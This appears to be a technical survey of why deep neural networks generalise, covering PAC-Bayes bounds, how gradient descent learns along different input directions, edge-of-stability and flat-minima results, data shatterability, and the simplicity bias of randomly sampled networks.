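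A network with two hidden layers of 600 units and about 0.8 million weights, trained to separate the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9, had an effective dimension of 2,429, or about 0.3% of the number of weights. The values in Mao's thesis for the terms of the bound imply a KL divergence of at most about 7,700 nats, equivalent to a description of about 11,000 bits. More than half of that comes from the distance between the initial and final weights, which the flatness of the Hessian does not remove.

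For a smaller network with one hidden layer of 600 units, the bound guarantees an error below 32%. Networks drawn from $Q$ had a test error of about 8.9%, and guessing would give about 50%, so the guarantee is informative but loose. The earlier paper *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) obtained a bound of 16.1% by optimising $Q$ numerically. The formula of Yang and colleagues gives a weaker bound, but it shows how the bound depends on the spectrum.

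The effective dimension depends on the choice of prior as well as on the network. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the threshold falls and the count approaches the total number of weights. More training examples also lower the threshold. The count describes only the neighbourhood of one solution, so it does not directly measure how complicated the classifier is.

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, estimated a related quantity without computing a Hessian. They trained many copies of each model on different amounts of data and measured how quickly the test loss fell as examples were added. When the loss is a full-rank quadratic, their measure equals half the number of weights. It was 609 ± 560 for a network trained on MNIST, or 0.8% of its 78,902 weights, and 5,805 ± 1,145 for one trained on CIFAR-10, or 1.9% of its 298,542 weights. Two different methods therefore indicate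 that only a small fraction of the directions in which the weights can vary affect the predictions, though the MNIST estimate is very uncertain.

### The order in which gradient descent learns

In a linear model, gradient descent turns the spectrum of the inputs into an order of learning. Put the $n$ inputs into the rows of a matrix $X$, so that the predictions are $Xw$ and the errors are $r = Xw - y$. The gradient of the loss $\|r\|^2/2n$ is $X^\top r/n$, and one step with step size $\alpha$ gives

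$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\alpha}{n} X^\top r_t$$

Multiplying by $X$ and subtracting $y$ shows how the errors change:

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \alpha K)\,r_t, \qquad K = \frac{1}{n}XX^\top$$

$K$ has a row and a column for every training example, and its non-zero eigenvalues are the same as those of the input correlation matrix. Each step multiplies the error along the $i$-th eigenvector of $K$ by $1 - \alpha\lambda_i$, so the fraction left after $t$ steps is $(1-\alpha\lambda_i)^t$.

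The table shows what remains after 100 steps of size 0.5 when the eigenvalues are $\lambda_i = e^{-0.2(i-1)}$, so each is about 82% of the one before.

| Direction | Eigenvalue | Error remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | less than one part in $10^{30}$ |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.02% |
| 20 | 0.022 | 32% |
| 30 | 0.0030 | 86% |
| 40 | 0.00041 | 98% |

The model has learned about the first ten directions and very little of the last ones. Training ten times as long would let it learn only about 12 more. If the same total variance were spread evenly over 50 directions, each eigenvalue would be about 0.11, and 100 steps would leave 0.3% of the error along each direction.

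Whether the solution is simple depends on both the optimiser and the data. Gradient descent learns the directions with large eigenvalues first, whereas Newton's method, which uses the Hessian to rescale each step, would remove the same fraction of the error along every direction. Gradient descent produces a simple solution only if training stops in time, because with enough steps it fits the labels along every direction with a non-zero eigenvalue, however small.

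A model can fit its training data exactly and still predict new data well. Mao's thesis cites a 2020 result by Bartlett and colleagues that shows this for the exact fit with the smallest weights in linear regression, if the data have a long tail of directions with little variation.

### One path shared by many networks

Deep networks trained on the same images also change in similar ways during training. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, varying the architecture, size, optimiser, step size, batch size, regularisation, data augmentation and starting weights. They saved each network about 70 times during training, for a total of 151,407 models.

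They described each model by the probabilities it assigned to the ten classes for all 50,000 training images, which takes 450,000 independent numbers. This makes it possible to compare networks whose weights have nothing in common. The distance between models $u$ and $v$ is the average over images of

$$-\log \sum_{c} \sqrt{p_u(c)\,p_v(c)}$$

where $p_u(c)$ is the probability that model $u$ gives to class $c$. The distance is zero when the models agree exactly. They then looked for a map with few dimensions that preserved the distances between all pairs of models. Their method resembles principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, but some of its coordinates subtract from the squared distance instead of adding to it.

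Measured by explained stress, three dimensions captured 76% of the distances and 50 captured 98%. For predictions on test images, the figures were 63% and 95%. In the 2025 analysis, Mao and colleagues added linear models to the map. Two dimensions then captured 71%, and 50 again captured 98%. They describe the deep networks as having 0.6 to 50 million weights, but the table in the original paper lists 0.3 to 43.9 million.

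Architecture affected the path most, followed by the optimiser and batch size. Larger networks followed nearly the same path as smaller ones of the same type, but in fewer steps. Mao and colleagues also started some networks from weights that fitted random labels. When these networks were trained on the true labels, their paths soon merged with the others. According to the 2025 analysis, however, training no longer explores a low-dimensional set of models when networks start very far from the usual initialisation. The dimension rises further if the inputs are not sloppy.

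Some similarity is unavoidable, because nearly every network starts by giving all classes equal probability and ends close to the true labels. The networks could have taken very different paths between these points, so the shared path is still informative. None of them took the shortest path, which would have improved the predictions for every image at the same rate. Mao and colleagues suggest that they took a longer path because they learned easy images before confusing ones.

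The shortest route also lies mostly within the same few dimensions. They infer from this that low dimensionality is not a direct consequence of gradient-based training. The evidence is weak because the route is a single curve computed between two given endpoints. All the networks were trained with SGD or Adam.

A low-dimensional path also does not mean that the learned functions are simple. The dimension depends only on how the models differ from one another, so a thousand copies of one very complicated function would occupy a single point. In a linear model whose eigenvalues are all equal, for example, the errors shrink at the same rate and the predictions move in a straight line to the labels. The path has one dimension even though the model has fitted every direction.

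The 2025 analysis finds this effect in linear regression too. The labels account for most of the spread of training paths in the largest few dimensions, and the random starting weights account for most of it in the rest. The number of dimensions the paths occupy depends on how fast the eigenvalues decay, how large the starting weights are relative to the true ones, and how long training lasts. With small starting weights and long training, this number can be low even when the eigenvalues barely decay, so the inputs don't have to be sloppy.

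### Random labels on the same inputs

Random labels are a serious problem for any explanation based on the inputs alone. Assigning labels at random doesn't change the photographs, so the spectrum of the inputs stays the same. Yet networks fit those labels, and the functions they learn must be complex to do so.

The PAC-Bayes bound must reflect this change. On a two-class task with random labels, any network has a 50% error on new data, so a valid bound must nearly always be at least that high. If the training error is close to zero, the complexity term must rise to about 0.5. The input spectrum cannot cause that rise, so the labels must cause it through the trained weights, either by making the Hessian less sloppy or moving the weights further from their starting point.

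The linear model shows what the inputs leave out. If its weights start at zero, the initial error is $-y$, and the squared error after $t$ steps is proportional to

$$\sum_i (1-\alpha\lambda_i)^{2t}\,(v_i^\top y)^2$$

where $v_i$ is the $i$-th eigenvector of $K$. The eigenvalues set the speed of learning along each direction, and the projection $v_i^\top y$ is the size of the labels' component along it. Labels are quick to learn only if they lie mainly along directions with large eigenvalues.

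If the four two-pixel pictures are labelled by overall brightness, the whole label vector lies along the direction with eigenvalue 32, and ten steps of gradient descent with a step size of 0.02 leave less than 0.01% of the error. If they are labelled by whether the left pixel is brighter than the right, the label vector lies along the direction with eigenvalue 2, and the same ten steps leave 66%. A third labelling, by which pixel is further from average brightness, has no component along either direction, so a linear model cannot learn any of it.

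For random labels of ±1 drawn independently, the expected value of $(v_i^\top y)^2$ is 1 for every eigenvector, so the labels favour no direction on average. With 50 examples and the eigenvalues in the earlier table, 100 steps would leave about 47% of the squared error on random labels and almost none on labels confined to the first ten directions.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) extends this calculation to very wide ReLU networks with one trained hidden layer. A different matrix replaces $K$. Each entry depends on how similar two inputs are and on how often a random ReLU unit is active for both. The matrix does not depend on the labels.

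The paper tests the prediction on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR, comparing the true labels with random labels and with the worst possible labels, which lie along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. The true labels had large projections onto the top eigenvectors, while the projections of random labels were nearly uniform. Gradient descent fitted the true labels faster, as predicted. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) also reports that correct labels align with the large eigenvalues much better than false ones do. This alignment is one reason networks trained on partly wrong labels learn the real patterns first.

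Mao and colleagues, who proposed the sloppiness explanation, accept part of the objection in the 2025 analysis. They grant that deep networks can fit completely random data, and conclude that the low dimension must come from the task, which includes the questions asked about the inputs as well as the inputs themselves. But in their mathematics they assume that the labels are aligned, by setting $y = Xw^*$ with true weights $w^*$ drawn with equal variance in every direction. The expected squared projection of the labels onto $v_i$ is then proportional to $\lambda_i$. With the eigenvalues in the earlier table, it would be about 45 times as large along direction 1 as along direction 20, and the first ten directions would carry 86% of the total.

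The synthetic experiments by Yang and colleagues have a similar limitation, because the teacher computes the labels from the inputs. Neither analysis explains why the labels people give to photographs should depend on the directions in which photographs vary most. An experiment that kept the sloppy inputs but made the labels depend on directions in which the inputs vary little would separate the effect of the inputs from that of the labels.

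The linear theory also predicts too large a difference in speed. In the example with 50 directions, the error along direction 1 halves in one step, but the error along direction 40 takes about 3,400. If the spectrum of the pixels governed deep networks in the same way, random labels should take thousands of times longer to fit than true ones. Zhang and colleagues found that they took only a small constant factor longer. Part of this discrepancy may arise because a classifier only needs to rank the right class first, not fit the labels exactly.

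The pixels' correlation matrix is also a poor substitute for the matrix that governs a network's training. It has at most 3,072 non-zero eigenvalues, so a linear model could not fit arbitrary labels on 50,000 photographs. A network's nonlinear units supply the missing directions. In ordinary networks, the weights also move far enough during training to change the governing matrix, which the theory of very wide networks rules out.

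## Large training steps and data that are hard to memorise

In a linear model, the step size affects how fast gradient descent learns each direction, provided the steps are small enough for training to converge. In a neural network, the step size also determines which solutions training can converge to. Recent work uses this fact to derive guarantees about the learned function, and their strength depends on the shape of the training data.

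Take a loss with a single weight, $\lambda\theta^2/2$, whose minimum is at zero. The gradient is $\lambda\theta$, so one step with step size $\eta$ gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_t$$

With $\eta = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 4$, each step multiplies the weight by −0.6, so the weight overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it. With $\lambda = 6$ the factor is −1.4, and each step takes the weight further away. The threshold is $\lambda = 2/\eta$, which is 5 here.

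Close to a minimum of a network's loss, the same rule applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the largest eigenvalue determines whether gradient descent stays nearby. In *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that, under a quadratic approximation of the loss, gradient descent stays near a minimum from every nearby starting point exactly when the largest eigenvalue is at most $2/\eta$. They call such a minimum stable. A larger step size $\eta$ lowers this limit, so gradient descent can settle only at flatter minima, meaning those with lower curvature.

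The largest eigenvalue tends to rise early in training until it is close to this limit, $2/\eta$. It then oscillates around the limit, often exceeding it, while the training loss continues to fall. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes the experiments in which Cohen and colleagues discovered it. On an exact quadratic, exceeding the limit would make training diverge, but the curvature of a network's loss changes as the weights move.

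### From curvature to the learned function

The guarantees apply to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained with squared loss. Each hidden unit contributes $a\max(0, u \cdot x - t)$ to the output, where $u$ is a direction of length 1, $t$ is a threshold and $a$ is the unit's strength. The unit is active when $u \cdot x > t$, and the function bends along the boundary $u \cdot x = t$.

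Qiao and colleagues showed for a single input that low curvature limits the total amount of bending. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, extended the result to any number of inputs. For every network whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most $2/\eta$,

$$\sum_k |a_k|\, g(u_k, t_k) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\eta} - \frac{1}{2} + (R+1)\sqrt{2L}$$

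where $L$ is the training loss and no input is longer than $R$. The right-hand side is a budget that shrinks as the steps get larger. For a network that fits its data exactly with $\eta = 0.4$, it is 2.

The weight $g$ depends on the training inputs. On each side of a unit's boundary, compute

$$p^2 \times (\text{average distance from the boundary}) \times \sqrt{1 + \|\bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $p$ is the share of training examples on that side and $\bar{x}$ is their average. Then $g$ is the smaller of the two results. Both sides count because a unit that is active on all but one example equals a linear function plus a unit that is active on that one example alone.

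The inequality comes from splitting the Hessian into two parts. One part measures how strongly the outputs respond to the weights. If a unit is active on many examples, a small change to its weights changes many outputs, which increases the curvature of the loss. The largest eigenvalue of this part is at least $1 + 2\sum_k |a_k| g(u_k,t_k)$. The other part is proportional to the network's errors, so it is zero when the fit is exact and otherwise adds the term in $L$.

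With 1,000 examples, a unit that is active on only one has $p^2 = (1/1000)^2$, or one millionth. A unit that is active on half of them has $p^2 = 1/4$, which is 250,000 times as large. The example's distance from the boundary has little effect on how much of the budget the unit uses. To raise the output by 1 at an isolated example a distance $s$ beyond the boundary, the unit needs a strength of $1/s$, which cancels the $s$ in $g$. If the inputs have length 1, the unit uses about 0.0000014 of the budget of 2, so memorising all 1,000 labels this way would use about 0.0014. Large steps therefore do almost nothing to prevent memorisation wherever a unit can isolate single examples.

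### One input: stable solutions cannot fit noise

When a network has only one input, a unit's boundary is a point on a line, and the unit is active on every example to one side of that point. The unit can therefore isolate only the examples at the two ends of the data. To fit a noisy label in the middle, the function has to bend sharply where there are hundreds of examples on either side.

Suppose 1,000 examples are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, the true function is zero, and the labels are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. Neighbouring examples are 0.002 apart, so a function that joins the data points with straight lines changes slope by almost 1,000 at a typical example. Multiplied by $g$, these changes add up to about 35,000. Gradient descent could settle on that function only with a step size below about 0.00003. Doubling the number of examples doubles both the number of slope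 changes and their average size, so the total grows as $n^2$.

Qiao and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every exact fit to such labels is unstable unless the step size is of order $1/n^2$, however many hidden units the network has.

They also prove that, inside the range of the data, the generalisation gap of stable solutions shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-2/5}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the network also fits the training labels at least as closely as the true function does, its squared error against the true function there shrinks as $n^{-4/5}$. This is the best possible rate for functions with limited bending, whereas very wide networks whose weights barely move cannot do better than $n^{-2/3}$ in the worst case. Near the ends of the range, $g$ falls to zero and the guarantee no longer holds. Qiao and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent reaches a solution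 with low enough training loss, though it did in their experiments.

Those experiments used 30 noisy examples of a tent-shaped function and a network with 100 hidden units. As the step size increased, gradient descent found functions with fewer bends. With large steps, most of the units' boundaries moved outside the range of the data, where they no longer affected the fit. With small steps, the network began to fit the noise. Since the data and the architecture stayed the same, the difference came from the optimiser. But the error was lowest at an intermediate step size, because steps that are too large leave the function too small a budget to bend enough to follow the tent.

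### Many inputs: neural shattering

With more inputs, a boundary becomes a flat surface that can cut off a few outlying examples in almost any direction. Liang and colleagues studied inputs spread uniformly through a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The number of separate caps that such surfaces can cut from the ball grows exponentially with $d$, while $g$ shrinks roughly as $(1-t)^{d+2}$ as the boundary approaches the edge of the ball. In ten dimensions, $g$ is on the order of $10^{-12}$ for a boundary at $t = 0.9$, so a unit there can be very strong and still use hardly any of the budget.

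Stable networks still generalise in this setting if they have enough data. The guaranteed gap shrinks as $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$, and Liang and colleagues prove that no guarantee covering all stable networks can shrink faster than $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. With a million examples and $d = 10$, ignoring constants, the guarantee is 0.53 and the lower limit is 0.08. With $d = 100$, the lower limit rises to 0.76. For networks with small weights, which weight decay favours, the corresponding rate is $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension, which gives about 0.03 for a million examples.

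To see whether training produces such networks, Liang and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, the largest eigenvalue oscillated around $2/\eta \approx 2.2$, as expected at the edge of stability. Each unit ended up active on at most about 10% of the examples but kept large weights, which they call neural shattering. The squared error was about 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1, which is the error of a network that fits the noise completely. In a second run, with a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, every unit stayed active and the error was 0.055.

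The two runs differed in both step size and weight decay, so they don't isolate the effect of large steps. They do show that a network can satisfy the curvature limit and still memorise noise, even when the true function is linear.

### Data shatterability

Photographs have thousands of dimensions, yet networks trained on them generalise. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, attribute this to the geometry of the data. They define data shatterability informally as how easily the boundaries of ReLU units can divide a dataset into many small, separate groups. Shatterability is a property of a particular distribution of points, unlike VC dimension, which is a property of a class of models.

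The proof uses half-space depth. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data on one side of any flat surface through it. For data spread evenly along a line segment, the midpoint has a depth of 1/2 and the ends have a depth of 0. For any chosen depth $T$, a unit that bends the function anywhere in the region deeper than $T$ must have at least a share $T$ of the data on each side of its boundary, so its factor $p^2$ is at least $T^2$. The curvature limit therefore restricts bending in the deep region. It restricts bending very little in the shallow region, and the proof treats the share of data there as possible error.

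Liang and colleagues propose measuring shatterability with a single number, which amounts to one divided by the average depth of the data. Evenly spread points on a segment have an average depth of 1/4, which gives a score of 4. On the surface of a sphere, a flat boundary can touch any point while leaving all the others on one side, so every depth is zero and the score is infinite. They recommend the measure mainly for data that look the same in every direction. It exaggerates the shatterability of data on a few lines in a high-dimensional space, where every boundary meets each line in at most one point unless it contains the line.

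The main positive result covers inputs drawn from a mixture of $J$ balls, each of dimension $m$, inside a space of any larger dimension. For all stable networks, the generalisation gap shrinks as $n^{-1/(2m+4)}$. This is still very slow, but the exponent depends on the dimension of the balls rather than that of the surrounding space. When a unit's boundary cuts through a ball, only the part of $u$ that lies along the ball's $m$ dimensions affects which of its examples activate the unit, so the extra directions in the surrounding space add no new ways to divide the ball.

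| Dimension $m$ | Rate | Value at 1 million examples | Extra data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{-1/6}$ | 0.10 | 64 times as much |
| 2 | $n^{-1/8}$ | 0.18 | 256 times as much |
| 10 | $n^{-1/24}$ | 0.56 | about 17 million times as much |

These values leave out constants, which may still depend on the surrounding dimension, and a factor of $J^{4/m}$. For 20 lines this factor is $20^4 = 160{,}000$, so the bound is vacuous for any realistic amount of data. The theorem can predict how the error changes with $n$ but not how large it is.

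For data on a sphere, no such guarantee is possible. Take any number of distinct inputs of length 1, with any labels between $-D$ and $D$. Liang and colleagues construct a network that fits every label exactly, using at most one hidden unit per example, and whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most

$$1 + \frac{D^2+2}{n}$$

For 1,000 examples labelled ±1, this is 1.003, so the network is stable for any step size up to about 1.99. Each unit outputs zero for all but one example, so the network can memorise random labels as easily as meaningful ones.

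The construction depends on the architecture as well as the data, because each unit needs its own threshold. Without thresholds, all boundaries pass through the centre of the sphere and split evenly spread data in half, so no unit can isolate an example. For such networks, Liang and colleagues obtain a guarantee of about $n^{-1/4}$.

### Spheres, lines and digits

One experiment tested the role of geometry by training the same network, from the same starting weights, on two sets of 2,000 inputs in 50 dimensions. One set lay on a sphere and the other on 20 randomly oriented lines. The labels came from a fixed quadratic function plus noise of variance 1. Both runs used a step size of 0.4, and in both the largest eigenvalue oscillated around 5.

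On the sphere, the network fitted the noisy labels within 2,000 steps. Its squared error against the noiseless function ended at 1.02, and most units were active on less than 10% of the data. On the lines, the error ended at 0.07, and many units were active on 10–40% of the data.

The inputs also changed the difficulty of the task. A purely quadratic function of 50 inputs has 1,275 coefficients, but on 20 lines through the origin, only 20 numbers, one per line, affect the labels. A least-squares fit restricted to quadratic functions would have had an average error of about 0.64 on the sphere and 0.01 on the lines, without any gradient descent. Geometry acting through the step size therefore does not account for the whole difference between the sphere and the lines, although the sphere result is still worse than the least-squares fit and the activity of the units matches the theory.

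Another experiment placed data on 20 lines in spaces of 10, 50, 100 and 500 dimensions. As the theorem predicts, the error fell as the number of examples grew, at nearly the same rate in each space. In five dimensions, moving the data from the surface of a ball towards its centre made the error fall faster.

The most realistic experiment compared 30,000 MNIST images with 30,000 vectors of Gaussian noise, both with 784 dimensions. The labels in both cases were the outputs of another ReLU network plus noise, not the digits' real classes. Gradient descent fitted the noisy labels on the Gaussian inputs within a few hundred steps. On MNIST, the error against the noiseless function began to rise only after thousands of steps. The images with the lowest depth had the largest errors.

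Liang and colleagues use the same idea to explain why Zhang and colleagues' network converged sooner on noise images than on photographs with random labels. In high dimensions, Gaussian vectors lie close to a sphere, where units can easily isolate them. The delay on MNIST could have other causes. Gaussian vectors with 784 entries have a length of about 28. Digit images with pixels between 0 and 1 are shorter because they are mostly black. Longer inputs produce larger gradients. Sloppy spectra would also slow the fitting of noise. An experiment that matched the lengths and the spectra but changed the depths could separate these explanations.

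### Random labels, other losses and small batches

The guarantee holds for every labelling of the inputs with labels in a fixed range. This makes it strong where it applies, but it applies equally to true and random labels. It therefore cannot explain why Zhang and colleagues' networks generalised from true labels but not from random ones, and neither can the spectrum of the inputs. The theorems do not cover those experiments, which used SGD and mostly deeper networks, but extending them would not solve this problem.

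The type of loss also matters. In *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, Qiao and Wang (2025) show that the result for one input fails for logistic loss, a standard choice for classification. For any labels on $n$ evenly spaced inputs, they construct a network with outputs of $\gamma$ or $-\gamma$ that classifies every example as labelled. Its largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most a constant times

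$$(n^2\gamma + 1)\,e^{-\gamma}$$

Logistic loss is nearly flat wherever the network is confident, so its curvature approaches zero as the outputs grow. With 1,000 examples, the expression is about 0.04 at $\gamma = 20$ and 0.000003 at $\gamma = 30$. A network can therefore memorise noise while its loss is arbitrarily flat, even with a single input.

Qiao and Wang don't show that gradient descent finds these networks. They do prove that the curvature limit still restricts bending wherever predictions remain uncertain. If training reaches a solution that predicts reasonably well, the error in those regions shrinks at a nearly optimal rate. But Soudry and colleagues showed that on separable data, gradient descent on this kind of loss makes the outputs grow without limit. The restriction fades as the outputs grow.

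The guarantees also apply to full-batch gradient descent, not SGD. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) analyses a model with many exact solutions, some of them arbitrarily sharp, in which SGD selects one particular sharpness. Whether SGD's solution is flatter or sharper than the one full-batch gradient descent finds in this model depends on the data, specifically on how unevenly the label noise is spread across directions.

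At the edge of stability, training may not settle at any single solution. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* argues that studying individual solutions may therefore be inadequate, and bounds the error using a fractal dimension of the set of weights that training keeps visiting. The theorems on stable networks avoid part of this problem because they cover every point with low enough curvature, whether or not it is a minimum, but they do not cover moments when the curvature is well above $2/\eta$.

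### The dispute over flatness

The idea that flat minima generalise better goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in the 1990s. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that flatness explains the success of gradient descent only if flat minima generalise well and gradient descent tends to find them. The stability limit supports the second claim, at least for large steps, but the first is more controversial.

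Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that any good solution can be made sharp without changing the function. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves every prediction the same but makes the loss much more sensitive to the outgoing weight. This does not contradict the theorems on stable networks, which don't imply that sharp solutions are bad. The strength $a_k$ of each unit is the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, so rescaling leaves the weighted sum unchanged. For an exact fit, that sum sets a minimum curvature that no rescaling can remove.

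Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, reach a similar conclusion for the flattest solutions. They study two-layer networks trained on Gaussian inputs, with labels that depend on only a few directions. They measure sharpness by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues rather than the largest one. Some networks that fit the training data exactly have hidden units pointing in the wrong directions, and these networks predict badly. With ReLU activations, they remain sharper than the flattest exact fit by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, however one rescales them. If the labels contain little noise and the network can closely approximate the true function, any exact fit generalises as long as its sharpness is within a constant factor of the minimum.

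The choice of measure matters. The network that memorises points on a sphere spreads its curvature over about as many directions as there are examples. Ignoring the contribution of the output bias, its largest eigenvalue shrinks as $1/n$, but the sum of its eigenvalues does not. Vardhan and colleagues also prove their main theorems for networks without thresholds, although they state that the results extend to networks with them.

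Vardhan and colleagues also discuss a counterexample by Wen and colleagues, in which some of the flattest networks fail to generalise. Its inputs are corners of a cube, and the argument requires every input to be an extreme point of the dataset. The corners of a cube all lie on a sphere, so this failure is consistent with the shatterability account. Vardhan and colleagues regard such inputs as less representative than Gaussian ones.

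Evidence from larger networks is less favourable to flatness. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that weight decay, data augmentation and even a training method designed to seek flat minima often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better generalisation. In small classification tasks, they could raise sharpness by tightening the decision boundary, and the networks still generalised perfectly. Some tasks require a function that changes abruptly, and for these tasks a limit on curvature can exclude the correct function.

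## Networks found by random sampling instead of gradient descent

The theories of margins, low rank and flat minima all attribute simplicity to the way gradient descent moves the weights. Chiang and colleagues (2023) defend a rival explanation in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. If simple functions fill most of the weight space that fits structured data, almost any method of finding a fit will find a simple function. Gradient descent would then make the search fast but have little influence on which function it finds.

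Guess-and-check, the crudest such method, redraws all the weights at random until a network fits the training data. Peleg and Hein compared it with SGD. Whether the resulting network generalises depends on how often random weights produce a good function. Suppose a draw gives the correct function with probability $p$. A function that is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of all inputs fits $n$ random examples with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$, at most $e^{-\epsilon n}$. Functions with an error above $\epsilon$ are therefore rare among the accepted networks once $e^{-\epsilon n}$ is much smaller than $p$.

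For example, let $p$ be one in a billion and $n$ be 1,000. A draw with an error above 3% has a probability below $10^{-13}$ of passing the check, so on average fewer than one accepted network in 10,000 has an error that high. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of functions the network can represent, but it does require the data to come from a function that random weights produce reasonably often. Randomly labelled data almost never come from such a function.

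### How often random weights produce each function

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured these probabilities for a network small enough to make this feasible. The network had seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output, with each input and the output either 0 or 1. There are $2^7 = 128$ possible inputs and therefore $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions, almost all of which the network could represent. The researchers randomly sampled up to ten billion settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

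If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact, some functions appeared again and again. The probability of the function ranked $r$ in order of frequency was close to

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln(2^{128})} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}$$

so the most common function accounted for about 1% of all draws. The formula has no adjustable constants. If it holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can reveal only the first ten of them. The rest is extrapolation.

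To see whether the common functions were simple, Valle Pérez and colleagues listed each function's 128 outputs in a fixed order and measured how well the resulting string compressed. Lempel-Ziv compression reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. For a string of length $n$ that is not constant, the complexity is

$$K_{LZ} = \log_2(n) \times \frac{N_{\text{forwards}} + N_{\text{backwards}}}{2}$$

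where each $N$ is the number of words found when reading in that direction. A constant string has a complexity of $\log_2 n$, which is 7 here. A function that copies the last input gives the string 0101…01, which splits into 0, 1 and a remainder that only repeats them. That makes three words in each direction and a complexity of 21. A string of coin flips splits into about twenty words and scores roughly 150.

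All the common functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the highest probability at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference. Other complexity measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula, gave similar results.

The measure is imperfect because it depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. Copying the second-to-last input gives 00110011…, which splits into four words and scores 28 instead of 21. When the weights for every input are drawn from the same distribution, the network is equally likely to copy any input, so this difference in complexity comes from the measure, not the functions.

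### Why a probable function must be simple

The exponential fall has a theoretical explanation. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights can in principle calculate the probability $P(f)$ of every function. They can then build a code in which each function has a string of about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits, so that a function with probability 1/1,024 takes ten bits. The shortest description of a function, $K(f)$, is therefore at most this length plus a constant $c$ for describing the network itself. Rearranging gives

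$$P(f) \le 2^{-K(f) + c}$$

Nobody can compute the shortest description in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues use a practical version of the bound, $P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$, where $\tilde{K}$ is an approximation such as Lempel-Ziv complexity. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. Earlier work found that the same bound describes other systems well, including the map from RNA sequences to their folded shapes.

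The bound allows a simple function to be rare. It does not prove that a network produces simple functions more often, because a network that produced all $2^{128}$ functions equally often would also satisfy it. The bound is informative only if describing the network takes far fewer bits than describing a typical function. With seven inputs, any function can be written down in 128 bits, and a network can hardly be described in far fewer, so the evidence at this size comes from the experiment.

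Valle Pérez and colleagues also found a bias toward simplicity in a larger network. They drew random weights for a four-layer convolutional network, recorded how it classified 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and estimated the probability of each labelling. Labellings were more probable when they had a low critical sample ratio, meaning that few images lay close to a decision boundary.

### A bound that responds to random labels

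The probability that a randomly drawn network fits the whole training set $S$ gives a guarantee on its error. Let $P(S)$ be that probability, and let $\epsilon$ be the average error on new data of the networks that fit. For two-class problems, a PAC-Bayes argument shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln(1/P(S)) + \ln(2n/\delta)}{n-1}$$

Valle Pérez and colleagues evaluated this bound for 10,000 training images divided into two groups of classes. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the bound was 13.4%, and networks trained with SGD had an error of 2.3%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 48.5% and 32.0%. A fully connected network had a bound of 51.8% on CIFAR-10, which is vacuous because guessing gives an error of 50%.

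Unlike the guarantees for large training steps, this one is weaker for random labels than for true ones. As Valle Pérez and colleagues randomised more of the labels, $P(S)$ fell by many orders of magnitude and the bound rose along with the true error. Data can therefore be defined as structured, for a given network, to the extent that random weights are likely to reproduce their labels.

The guarantee covers randomly sampled networks. Applying it to trained networks requires assuming that SGD finds each network that fits the data about as often as random sampling would.

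### Making the preference weaker

A correlation between simplicity and good generalisation does not show that one causes the other, because some other property of the networks could be responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*) therefore looked for a way to change the preference for simplicity and see whether generalisation changed with it.

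Rescaling the weights of random ReLU networks hardly changes which functions appear. Scale matters more in networks that use the tanh function, which squeezes every input into the range from −1 to 1. When the weights are large, most tanh units output values near −1 or 1, and small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Physicists call this the chaotic regime, and random networks in it produce complex functions much more often than those with small weights.

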